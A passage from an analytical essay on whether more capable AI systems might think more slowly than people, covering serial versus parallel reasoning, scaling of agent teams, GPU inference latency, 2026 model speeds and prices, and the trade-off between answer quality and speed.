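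These results conflict less than they seem to. In the experiments that favoured parallel attempts, the researchers made the model continue after it had reached an answer. A model that rereads its own mistake may keep it, which a new attempt avoids by starting afresh. In the network task, a short chain ends before the model reaches an answer. A longer chain seems to help until it is long enough to reach an answer, after which another attempt is often a better use of tokens. Mirtaheri and colleagues expect the best mixture of longer chains and parallel attempts to depend on the problem, and report diminishing returns once a chain is long enough.

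However, a method that uses more computation can still finish sooner. In *UniT* (2026), which tests models that generate images, four rounds of refinement match the quality of ten independent attempts. The rounds must run one after another, but the attempts can run at the same time. If every image takes equally long to generate, the parallel method uses 2.5 times as much computation and finishes in a quarter of the time. A superintelligence with plenty of hardware might accept that trade. For such a system, the efficiency of parallel attempts matters less than whether they can succeed with any feasible amount of computation. They can in the image task, but not in a large enough version of the network task.

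### Ways to shorten the chain

The human brain, in which billions of neurons work at the same time, gives some reason to think that intelligence is mostly parallel. People recognise a face in less than half a second. If each neural step takes a millisecond, that allows at most a few hundred steps in sequence, fewer than in almost any computer program. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this argument in 1982 to suggest that the brain must rely on massive parallelism.

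But the time it takes to recognise a face does not show how many sequential steps research needs. At 1,000 steps a second, a working year of 2,000 hours allows about seven billion steps. A mathematician who spends a year on a proof may need a large share of them or very few.

Some AI reasoning may also be sequential out of habit. *Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"* argues that reasoning often runs step by step because of how engineers organise the computation, not because the question requires it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) compares a reasoning model's output to the transcript of a town hall meeting and calls for systems in which several lines of deliberation run in parallel, split and merge. If one part of a chain of thought proposes an idea and another criticises a different idea, the two could run at the same time.

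Guessing ahead can shorten a chain that really is serial. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first error and corrects that one. If each guess has an 80 percent chance of being right, guessing four tokens at a time advances the text by about 3.4 tokens per pass. Guessing more tokens at a time helps less and less, and at this accuracy the average can never exceed five. *Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"* describes the gain as a small constant factor.

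When the next step is unpredictable, a system can try every possibility. If each step has two possible outcomes, about 1,000 processors can follow all the branches ten steps ahead, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and so complete ten steps in the time of one. Every further step doubles the number of processors needed. Accurate guesses require much less computation. If a simpler helper guessed each step correctly 99 times in 100, the large system could advance by nearly 100 steps per check. But a superintelligence surpasses the helper precisely where the helper cannot predict its thoughts, so guessing ahead would probably save the least time on its most original work.

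Better insight may remove steps, as it did for the engineer who saw that 900 of the 1,000 steps in a bridge assessment were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues suggest that people can sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one that serves the same purpose. For example, a computer can quickly tell whether a large number is prime, although nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A more intelligent system should be better at finding such shortcuts, so its chains of reasoning could be shorter than a person's. But it might use the time it saved to attempt harder problems, until its chains were as long as before.

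### A thousand copies against one faster mind

Amdahl's law also applies to whole minds. If 5 percent of a project has to happen in sequence, 1,000 copies of a mind finish it 19.6 times as fast as one copy would. A mind that runs 1,000 times faster speeds up the serial part as well, so it finishes the thinking 1,000 times as fast.

Copies also have to coordinate. If a thousand copies each send all the others a 100-word update every hour, each has to read about 100,000 words an hour. Organizing them in a hierarchy reduces the reading, but messages then pass through several levels, which can lose detail and adds steps to the critical path.

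In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace extends her point about slow-moving companies such as Target to governments and academic fields. A commenter on the post claims the same of science as a whole. By this person's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The total number of advances would then hardly depend on how many scientists there are, perhaps because each can read only a few papers and they mostly read the same ones. Another commenter, who did experiments on graphene, replies that the easy discoveries are made first. The earliest experiments were simple, and each later one was much harder. On this view, extra scientists do help, but they face harder problems. Counts of discoveries cannot show which explanation is correct.

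Economists summarise these losses in an exponent, λ (lambda). If N researchers work side by side, the rate of progress is proportional to N^λ. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate when λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 when λ is 0.5. The shortfall, which economists call "stepping on toes", arises because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Copies of one AI model may explain things to each other more easily than people do, but they are also more likely to have the same idea.

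According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Ord considers this estimate close to economists' estimates for human teams.

| λ | Speedup from 1,000 copies | Copies needed to match one mind at 1,000 times the speed |
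|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 126 | about 19,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Copies are therefore an inefficient substitute for speed, but they can make up for a moderate loss of it. If a new system is more intelligent than its predecessor but 30 times slower, about 900 copies restore the old pace when λ is 0.5, and about 130 when it is 0.7. This assumes that the power law holds for groups of that size. If 5 percent of the work were serial, the speedup could not exceed 20, and no number of copies could restore the old pace.

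### Groups of AI agents in 2026

Evidence on how well AI agents work together is recent and mixed. In April 2026, The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* described a comparison of single agents with five kinds of team on two sets of reasoning problems. With equal computation, the single agent almost always matched or beat every kind of team. The researchers think this is because information can get lost whenever one agent hands work to another. Teams did better when the input contained many deliberate errors, because dividing the text helped them pick out what mattered.

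On longer tasks, by contrast, a second agent may help more than extra time. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents that worked alone on one task scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared their findings scored 57.4 after six hours, which is the same twelve agent-hours as one agent working for twelve. But the better of two agents that didn't communicate scored 57.6, so the gain came mostly from the second attempt. The test may be slightly unfair to the six-hour agents, since they were working to a twelve-hour plan.

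Communication seems to help more when a task has natural parts. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) compares methods on a route-planning task. On single-floor maps, the team reached the target in 39 of 40 runs, a single agent in 32, and the best of three independent agents in 31. The team typically took about as long as the single agent. On a two-floor task, the team succeeded in 19 runs, the single agent in 9, and the best of six independent agents in 16. Each team member saw only its own floor, while the single agent had to handle both. *AutoSwarm* (2026) also reports that organised groups completed 10 to 15 percentage points more of a set of long software tasks, depending on the model. Such gains alone don't show how much comes from teamwork and how much from extra computation.

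These groups were small, and larger ones gained less from each added member. Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. A group can also be too large. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on research linked to NTT Research and Harvard, describes a game in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to agree on the country. Sixteen agents did best, because smaller groups had too little evidence and larger ones split into opposing camps.

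The futurist Ramez Naam reviews such results in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* and concludes that adding agents mainly increases speed. He finds that on harder problems, each doubling of the number of agents brings a small gain, which stays the same or shrinks with further doublings. He contrasts this with models of an intelligence explosion, in which doubling the number of AI researchers doubles their output or, in one case, multiplies the rate of software improvement by 2.6. Naam admits that there is little data on large groups and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion.

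His conclusion counts against the idea that many copies of an ordinary system add up to a superintelligence. It is more encouraging for a system that is already superintelligent but slow, because that system already has the quality that extra agents fail to supply, and they can make it faster.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, shows how much time copies might save. In September 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent if the work divided perfectly. If Ord's range for λ applied here, one agent would have needed only one to six years. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gives less than 10 percent of the credit to the use of many agents and most of it to the model itself. He also thinks 1,000 agents might have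 done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive.

One result contradicts the view that groups only save time. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper in which researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, gave single agents plenty of time and resources. Teams still scored higher on some benchmarks, and the single agent failed one task entirely. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, and much AI research is work of this kind. Coordination may also get easier. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* reports that agents now organise their own group work, although its author had expected that people would need to design it. OpenAI trains some models alongside other agents so that they learn to do this, so estimates of λ from 2026 could soon be too low.

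Brown nevertheless doesn't expect groups of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he thinks a threefold gain is possible. With λ at 0.5, nine agents working in parallel would be three times as fast as one, and 10,000 would be 100 times as fast. His lower estimate makes sense if agents spend most of their time waiting for experiments, since extra copies cannot speed up a running experiment.

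## How fast AI models think today

A chain of reasoning that cannot be split any further finishes sooner only if each step takes less time. Computers seem to have a huge advantage here. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second, or ten million times as often. A system that thought ten million times faster than a person would get through a year of human thought in about three seconds. Even if greater intelligence required a million times as many steps, such a system would still be faster than people.

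### Clock ticks and useful steps

The researcher Ege Erdil rejects this comparison in a 2024 post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but no useful part of a model's work fits into one tick. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, takes about 30 ticks to reach the nearest store of data on the chip and 200 to 350 to reach the next one.

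Most of a language model's work consists of matrix multiplications, in which the chip combines the numbers that represent the text with large tables of numbers that the model learned in training (its parameters). An A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds (µs) for even the smallest matrix multiplication, because starting the work and moving the data take time. A multiplication large enough to use most of the chip's power takes at least 100 µs. Erdil assumes a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer that must happen in sequence:

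200 multiplications × 100 µs = 20 milliseconds per token

A model that takes 20 milliseconds for each forward pass generates a response at 50 tokens a second, since each pass depends on the token from the pass before. In that time, the GPU's clock ticks about 28 million times, while a neuron can fire four times. The GPU can process many users' requests at once, but this raises total throughput without shortening any user's wait.

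Erdil also denies that models think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough to run a large language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But he is comparing computing capacity, which doesn't make a person finish any sooner. People still take about a quarter of a second to read a word.

A commenter on the post, who works on AI chips, thinks special hardware could recover most of the lost advantage. If every parameter of a model the size of GPT-3.5 had its own circuit, the model might run one to two million times faster than a brain. The hardware would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor. Someone objects that a network with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about 2 square kilometres, so signal delay would slow it down. The commenter answers that each cluster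 of chips could compute one layer, but doesn't expect anyone to build this, because slower machines that many users share earn more from the same silicon.

### Splitting each multiplication among many chips

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had estimated a much higher speed in 2022. He assumed that a builder who wanted speed would split each matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different GPU. A wider model would then need more GPUs but take hardly any more time.

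How long a multiplication takes depends on the size of the blocks. Suppose a GPU does C calculations a second and moves M bytes a second to and from its memory. Multiplying a block *m* numbers wide by *m* inputs at once takes 2*m*³ calculations and moves about 6*m*² bytes. With large blocks, the calculations take longer than moving the data. With small ones, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data. The two times are equal when *m* = 3C/M, and the multiplication then takes:

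time = 54C²/M³

Each second, an A100 GPU does 312 trillion calculations and moves about 2 trillion bytes, so the best block is about 470 numbers wide and takes 0.7 µs to multiply. Limits on the network between machines raise this to 1.2 µs. Steinhardt also allowed for GPUs running below full efficiency and for 1.5 µs of fixed delay, which brought the time to 4 or 5 µs. A model like DeepMind's Chinchilla needs 160 matrix multiplications in a row, so a forward pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds. At that speed, the model handles about 1,400 tokens a second and completes more than 300 passes in the time a person needs to read one word.

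Steinhardt's figure is about 28 times Erdil's. He counts 160 multiplications instead of 200, which explains a factor of 1.25. The remaining factor of 22 comes from the time per multiplication, which is 4.5 µs instead of 100 µs. The times differ because Erdil runs each multiplication on one chip at high efficiency and Steinhardt spreads it over 500 to 2,000 chips. They hardly disagree about the chip, since 4.5 µs is also the minimum that Erdil gives for an A100.

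Smaller blocks allow even higher speeds. If a builder makes the blocks *k* times narrower and processes *k* times fewer inputs at once, each GPU does *k*³ times fewer calculations but moves only *k*² times less data. Moving the data now takes most of the time, so the multiplication finishes *k*² times sooner, but each GPU does only 1/*k* as many calculations per second. With *k* = 2, the model runs four times as fast and total throughput halves. In a later forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like*, Steinhardt uses this rule to argue that a model running at five times human speed could run at 125 times human speed at one-fifth of the throughput.

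Fixed delays limit this gain because they don't shrink with the blocks. If 1.5 of the 4.5 µs are fixed, shrinking the blocks can make the multiplication at most three times as fast.

### Why more chips eventually slow a model down

A later and more detailed analysis, *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), asks why companies don't run their models much faster if they could quadruple the speed each time they halved efficiency. Erdil divides the time per token into calculation, reading from memory, sending data between GPUs, and the fixed delay of each operation, which he calls latency. He looks for the fastest arrangement of chips at each price.

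A simplified version of his model assumes that the network can carry unlimited data, but with a delay:

time per token = multiplications in sequence × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + model size / (N × memory speed)

After each multiplication on a system of N GPUs, groups of about √N GPUs have to combine their partial results by passing them along a chain, which takes about 1 µs per hop. Adding GPUs shortens the time spent reading the model from memory but lengthens the time spent combining results.

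Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes. It needs 320 multiplications in sequence, by Erdil's count of four per layer. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so the formula gives these times:

| GPUs | Reading memory | Combining results | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
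| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

The best number is 26. Beyond that, more GPUs make the model slower, even for a builder with unlimited money.

A larger machine is slower here too, but nearly all of the delay comes from electronics and software, which engineers can improve, rather than from the speed of light. Light travels 300 m in the microsecond that one hop takes, while the GPUs in one machine sit within about a metre of each other. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Erdil's analysis, reports in its summary, *Inference Economics of Language Models*, that one standard method of combining results among the eight GPUs in a machine takes 30 µs, enough time for light to travel 9 km, even if the result is a single byte.

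These delays also explain why Steinhardt's estimate was too high for GPUs. He allowed 1.5 µs of delay for combining one set of results, but the formula in Erdil's full model gives about 39 µs for 512 H100s in 64 machines. Doing this 160 times per token takes more than 6 milliseconds, which limits speed to about 160 tokens a second. In 2024, the fastest company running Llama 3 70B on Nvidia chips reached about 150.

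Erdil also derives two rules of thumb. The first is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large writes a tenth as many tokens per second. Google's PaLM models fit this closely. With 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, their best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. The second rule is that speed rises only with the cube root of memory speed, so memory that is twice as fast cuts the time per token by about a fifth.

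The square-root rule supports the argument that a superintelligence could be slow. If greater intelligence requires larger models, smarter models will take longer to produce each token, and adding GPUs cannot fully make up for the delay. Erdil finds that each new Nvidia generation raises speed by only about 25 percent at a given cost per token, so it would take about ten generations to offset a hundredfold increase in model size.

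But better models have not been slower per token. Steinhardt's colleague Lev McKinney timed GPT-4 at about eight tokens a second in April 2023 for *What will GPT-2030 look like*. The far more capable Claude Opus 5 wrote 52.8 tokens a second in 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One reason is that developers have found ways to improve models without using more parameters for each token. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token.

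Long reasoning can also slow a model down, because the model has to read stored data about every earlier token to write each new one. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, the data for 100,000 tokens takes up 36 gigabytes, compared with 244 gigabytes for the model's parameters. If a group of GPUs handles more than about seven requests of this length at once, reading this data takes longer than reading the parameters. The amount of data depends heavily on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores about a sixth as much per token.

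### Speeds and prices in 2026

Leading models still run at about the speed Erdil estimated in 2024. Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes 78.1. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes 750 tokens a second as up to 14 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies a standard speed of about 54. Prices differ more than speeds do. A million output tokens cost $20 on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* product page, and $3.96 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

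These are typical speeds, and they change with demand. A commenter on *What will GPT-2030 look like* notes that the same version of GPT-4 wrote about 50 tokens a second shortly after its release but only 20 later.

Some companies sell extra speed. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode that ran Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the usual speed. It cost six times the normal price, $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison, 2026). The premium has since come down. By late 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for its coding tool listed $40 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 for Claude Fable 5.2, still for a speedup of up to 2.5 times.

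Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who doesn't work for the company, explains the price by comparing GPUs to buses. A bus that left as soon as one passenger boarded would get that passenger there sooner but carry far fewer people per day. Similarly, a GPU that handles fewer requests at once answers each one sooner, but fewer customers share its cost.

On GPUs, this method reaches its limit quickly. For five models on H100s, Erdil calculates both the highest possible speed and the speed that would give customers the best value, assuming they pay well for fast tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest speed is 122 tokens a second, twice the best-value speed of 61. For the other four models, the ratio is between about 1.6 and 1.9. Anthropic's factor of 2.5 is only slightly larger, which suggests that a company needs different chips to go much faster.

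In February 2026, OpenAI began to use such chips, made by Cerebras, which builds each processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) announced a model that generated more than 1,000 tokens a second. It was a smaller version of the company's main coding model, so part of its speed came from its size. In September, the Chinese outlet 新智元's *OpenAI关停史上最快模型* (2026) reported that OpenAI was retiring the model after about seven months because use had fallen and better models were available.

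By then OpenAI had put a leading model on the same kind of hardware. Its Ultrafast mode, previewed in August, runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second for a small group of customers. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claims that this doesn't reduce quality, though the company has an interest in saying so. If the claim is right, a leading model can run at more than half of Steinhardt's 1,400 tokens a second, a speed that seemed out of reach on GPUs.

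Faster memory alone would probably not have achieved this. Erdil's example is Groq, another specialist maker, whose chips read their memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100. In 2024 these chips ran models only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based services, about what the cube-root rule predicts. Cerebras' gain is larger partly because OpenAI compares Ultrafast with its standard service, which doesn't aim for maximum speed. Signals between parts of a very large chip can also stay on the same piece of silicon, an advantage that Groq's small chips lack.

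### From tokens to thoughts

A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second and 71 seconds at 1,400. But a model that writes faster can still take longer to reach the same result if it needs more tokens. For example, a model that needs 200,000 tokens at 1,000 a second takes 200 seconds, while one that needs 5,000 tokens at 50 a second takes 100.

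Comparing models with people also requires an estimate of how fast people think. *What will GPT-2030 look like* cites a 2016 study by Korba, who found that people think in flashes of words at about 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 if those flashes are spelled out as full sentences. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 8 or 93 tokens a second. Steinhardt prefers the lower rate because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen.

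The table divides the speed of each model by both rates.

| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 tokens | Relative to 380 words a minute | Relative to 4,200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 32 minutes | 6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 31 minutes | 6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 21 minutes | 9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 13 minutes | 16 | 1.4 |
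| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 2 minutes 13 seconds | 90 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 120 | 11 |

Steinhardt's median forecast was that models in 2030 would run at five times human speed and could be sped up to 125 times. By his preferred measure, models had roughly reached both speeds in 2026, though the higher one came from specialised chips rather than the method he had in mind, splitting work among GPUs.

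Both columns may still mislead. Steinhardt notes that language models are wordy, so each word conveys less than a word of human thought. But a model's output often includes finished code or text, and human writing is much slower than human thought. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts human typing at about one word a second and a model's output at about 20. Much human thought may also be wordless, and nobody has a good way to convert a mental image into tokens.

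### From tokens to whole tasks

A model doing real work also spends time on things other than writing tokens. An agent fixing a program has to open files, run the code and wait for tests to finish. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens and 50 such tool calls. If each call takes ten seconds and the model needs two more seconds before it writes its next token, waiting adds ten minutes.

| Tokens per second | Writing | Waiting | Whole task | Speed ratio if a person needs eight hours |
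|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 minutes | 10 minutes | 43 minutes | 11 |
| 125 | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 23 minutes | 21 |
| 1,400 | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 43 |

Writing tokens 28 times as fast makes the whole task less than four times as fast, because the waiting doesn't speed up. This is another example of Amdahl's law.

Companies have also begun to shorten the waits. When OpenAI introduced Codex-Spark, it cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80 percent and halved the time to the first token, according to Techzine's *OpenAI ruilt met GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Nvidia in voor Cerebras*. Anthropic's fast mode mainly speeds up output, not the time before the first token, according to the company's *Fast mode* guide for programmers. Shorter waits matter more as models get faster. In the example, removing the two-second delays would save less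 than 4 percent of the time at 50 tokens a second but about 15 percent at 1,400.

Mistakes also slow models down. If half of an agent's attempts fail and it has to start again each time, it needs two attempts on average, which halves the speed ratio. Someone also has to check for failures, and if a person spends an hour checking each attempt, the checking takes longer than the work.

How much faster computers are than people depends on the task. The commenter who compared typing speeds says computers are about 20 times faster at writing text but at least ten billion times faster at multiplying large numbers. Another commenter couldn't think of any AI system that outperformed people but was slower. Someone replied with the example of chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers could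 play as well as the best people only if they had orders of magnitude more time per move.

In the narrow domain of chess, a program given that much time was the kind of strong but slow mind that Bostrom's categories leave out. Chess programs soon became faster as hardware and software improved, and they now beat the best people even in very fast games. Machines may often be slow when they first reach human level at something, if their makers have to use all the computation they can get.

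Language models may be going through a similar phase with their longest tasks. OpenAI says its leading models can work on their own for hours, days or weeks. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second for a week would produce about 30 million tokens. At 750 tokens a second, it would produce the same number in about 11 hours. People might take months over such a task or be unable to do it at all. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours, but there is no human time to compare it with because mathematicians had never solved the problem.

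For desk work that models can do as well as people, it seems reasonable to estimate that models in 2026 are between about 1 and 100 times as fast. The low end assumes standard service and the faster estimate of human thought, while the high end assumes special chips and the slower estimate. Wordy reasoning, failed attempts or long waits could make a model slower than a person. For most of this work, a ratio near 10 seems more likely than either extreme, though this is a judgement based on token speeds and made-up examples, not on timed comparisons of many whole tasks.

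The range may also move up. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs can be faster*, argues that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and lists ways to reduce delays further, including chips that compute with light. But at 2026 speeds, a more intelligent system could lengthen its thoughts much less than the comparison of clock speeds suggests before it became slower than a person. If today's models think 10 times as fast as a person, and a more intelligent system needs 100 times as many sequential steps for each thought on the same hardware, it would take 10 times as long as a person.

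## Whether a better but slower system would be preferred

Faster chips could offset the delay from a longer chain of reasoning, but they cost more per token, and a developer could spend the same money on a larger model or on even longer reasoning. If customers kept choosing better answers over faster ones, the most capable systems would stay slow even where faster ones were physically possible.

### Barnett's argument for slow minds

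The researcher Matthew Barnett made this case in an online discussion when GPT-4 was among the best models. He argues that speed of thought trades off against quality. A language model with fewer layers writes faster but worse, and a program that picks words at random is faster still. A designer has to choose some point between random output and a very large, slow model. Barnett sees no fundamental reason why the best point should be far faster than human thought.

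Barnett notes that GPT-4 wrote fewer tokens per second than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, yet people preferred it for a large share of tasks, and he preferred it for most. As models become more general, he expects people to give them larger and more complex problems, for which a better answer is worth a longer wait. He doesn't think distant physical limits on speed change this, because the choice depends on how much quality improves for a given delay. People will build very large models and accept the delay if physics allows such models to be extremely useful, and they will give up some quality for speed if it allows extremely useful models that are very fast.

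Barnett guesses that AI systems doing the most complex and important work will settle within one or two orders of magnitude of human speed, at most about 100 times as fast. For some highly important tasks they may even be slower than people, because good decisions will matter so much. He calls the guess speculative and accepts that other uses will favour speed, as arithmetic already does.

A simple calculation shows how systems could stay slow while hardware improves. Suppose a company asks an AI system to design a chip. Each tenfold increase in the amount of thinking adds $10 million to the value of the design, and each day of delay costs the company $1 million. If the system thinks for *t* days on hardware with speed *s*, the net value in millions of dollars is:

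value = 10 × log₁₀(s × t) − t

This is highest when *t* is 10 / ln 10, or about 4.3 days, whatever the speed of the hardware. Hardware that runs ten times as fast makes the design worth $10 million more, but the company still waits 4.3 days because it uses all the extra speed for more thinking.

The result depends on the assumption that more thinking always helps. If the design stops improving at some point, any further increase in speed shortens the wait. Arithmetic is an extreme case, because a correct answer can't be improved.

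People's choices in 2026 point in both directions. Use of OpenAI's very fast Codex-Spark fell as better models became available, but the software developer Alderson found Anthropic's Fable so slow that he soon went back to Opus. He still thinks speed matters little when only a few large, slow models can do the work, because people who use a faster one spend the time they saved fixing what it broke.

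Suppose a fast model takes ten minutes per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, while a slow one takes 40 minutes and succeeds four times in five. On average, the fast model needs 100 minutes to succeed and the slow one needs 50. If a new version of the fast model succeeds half the time, it needs 20 minutes on average, which is less than the slow model needs.

A preference for slow models would not prove that their answers are better. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* points out that users may take a pause as a sign that the system is thinking. Most of these choices also involve waits of seconds or minutes, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone would wait a month.

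### An economy that doubles in weeks

Another participant in the discussion replied that Barnett's reasoning would no longer hold deep into an intelligence explosion, when they expect the economy to double in size every few weeks. Designing and building factories and machines that quickly would require minds that think far faster than people do. The participant also expects many users to prefer faster models much sooner than that, including for work where speed matters more than quality.

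An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. If it doubled every three weeks, it would be growing about 400 times as fast. A company that now takes a month to make a major decision would have less than two hours before the economy changed as much as it now does in a month. In the chip example, if each day of delay cost 400 times as much, the best thinking time would fall from 4.3 days to about 16 minutes.

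A factor of 400 is only four times Barnett's upper figure of 100, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The reply also assumes rapid growth. If slow minds hold the economy back, it may never double in weeks, and the demand for minds 400 times as fast as people may never arise. But even smaller rises in the growth rate would make delay more expensive and gradually push users towards faster systems.

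### Whether better answers need more computation

Barnett's trade-off assumes that greater intelligence needs more computation per thought. A 2026 experiment supports this when the same model works on harder problems, but not when a better model replaces a worse one. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 unsolved conjectures from a list of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who maintains the list, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

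OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the five models, solved two of the conjectures. The others, including OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so the same budget bought roughly half as many. The better model therefore succeeded with less text, although each of its tokens may have taken more computation, and price is only a rough guide to computation.

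In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. The table covers all its successful runs.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Time per successful run | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 hours | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 hours | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours | $405 and $1,384 |

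The two problems that Astra solved every time took it less than 20 hours. Every success on the other three took at least 20 hours and cost more than $300, which suggests that harder problems need longer thought. But the attempts differed in budget and set-up, and luck played a part. Problem 74 took five hours in one run and 19 in another, and running several attempts side by side would have raised the chance of solving problems 548 and 571 without taking longer. Extra effort often achieved nothing. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more leads to more solutions, but call for a systematic study of how many more.

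In the main test, money was a tighter limit than time. Astra's two successful attempts cost about $15 an hour, and at that rate the $300 budget lasts 20 hours. Its other 66 attempts all ran out of money before reaching the 72-hour limit. At the same rate, a customer willing to wait the full three days would have had to pay over $1,000 per problem.

### Whether slowness is a passing phase

When one system needs a lot of computation to reach some level of ability, later systems usually need less. One way to achieve this is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one's answers. The small model runs faster and keeps part of the large one's ability. In 2021, Google researchers working on the Switch Transformer shrank large models by up to 99 percent and kept about 30 percent of their advantage over an ordinary small model. Distillation can therefore pass part of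 an advance on to faster models, but the large, slow model has to exist first, and at that degree of compression it remains clearly better.

Better designs and training methods also reduce the computation needed. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, calculated in 2020 that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 18 times less computation within five years. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used 48 of Google's AI chips. The next year, its successor used four and beat that version by 100 games to none. In July 2024, Willison relayed the writer Drew Breunig's observation in *Smaller, Cheaper, Faster, Sober* that the best language models were converging on GPT-4's level of ability while becoming smaller and faster.

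If thinking time fell in proportion to the computation needed, and that computation fell 18-fold every five years, a system that started 100 times slower than a person would reach human speed in about eight years. If the savings came only from smaller models, it would take about 16 years, because by Erdil's rule time per token falls only with the square root of model size.

So slowness at any fixed level of ability looks temporary. But Barnett's claim is about the most demanding work, where people may keep using gains in speed to tackle harder problems. His evidence about tokens has held up poorly, since Claude Opus 5 is both better and faster than GPT-4 was in April 2023. His claim about whole tasks has held up better, since people who once waited seconds for a chatbot's answer now let agents work for hours or days. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* predicted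 this kind of split, suggesting that if AI systems used long searches to improve their answers, they might become slower than people at sufficiently hard tasks while staying faster at easier ones.

### Chess programs with extra time

The most promising example in that discussion of a system better than people but slower is still a 1997 chess program given extra time. According to Erdil, programs on ordinary computers had Elo ratings of 2,400 to 2,500, while Kasparov had about 2,800. If each doubling of thinking time added 60 points, a common rule of thumb for chess programs, six doublings would have closed the gap. The program would have needed about three hours for each move instead of three minutes, or more than five days for the 40 moves of a typical game.

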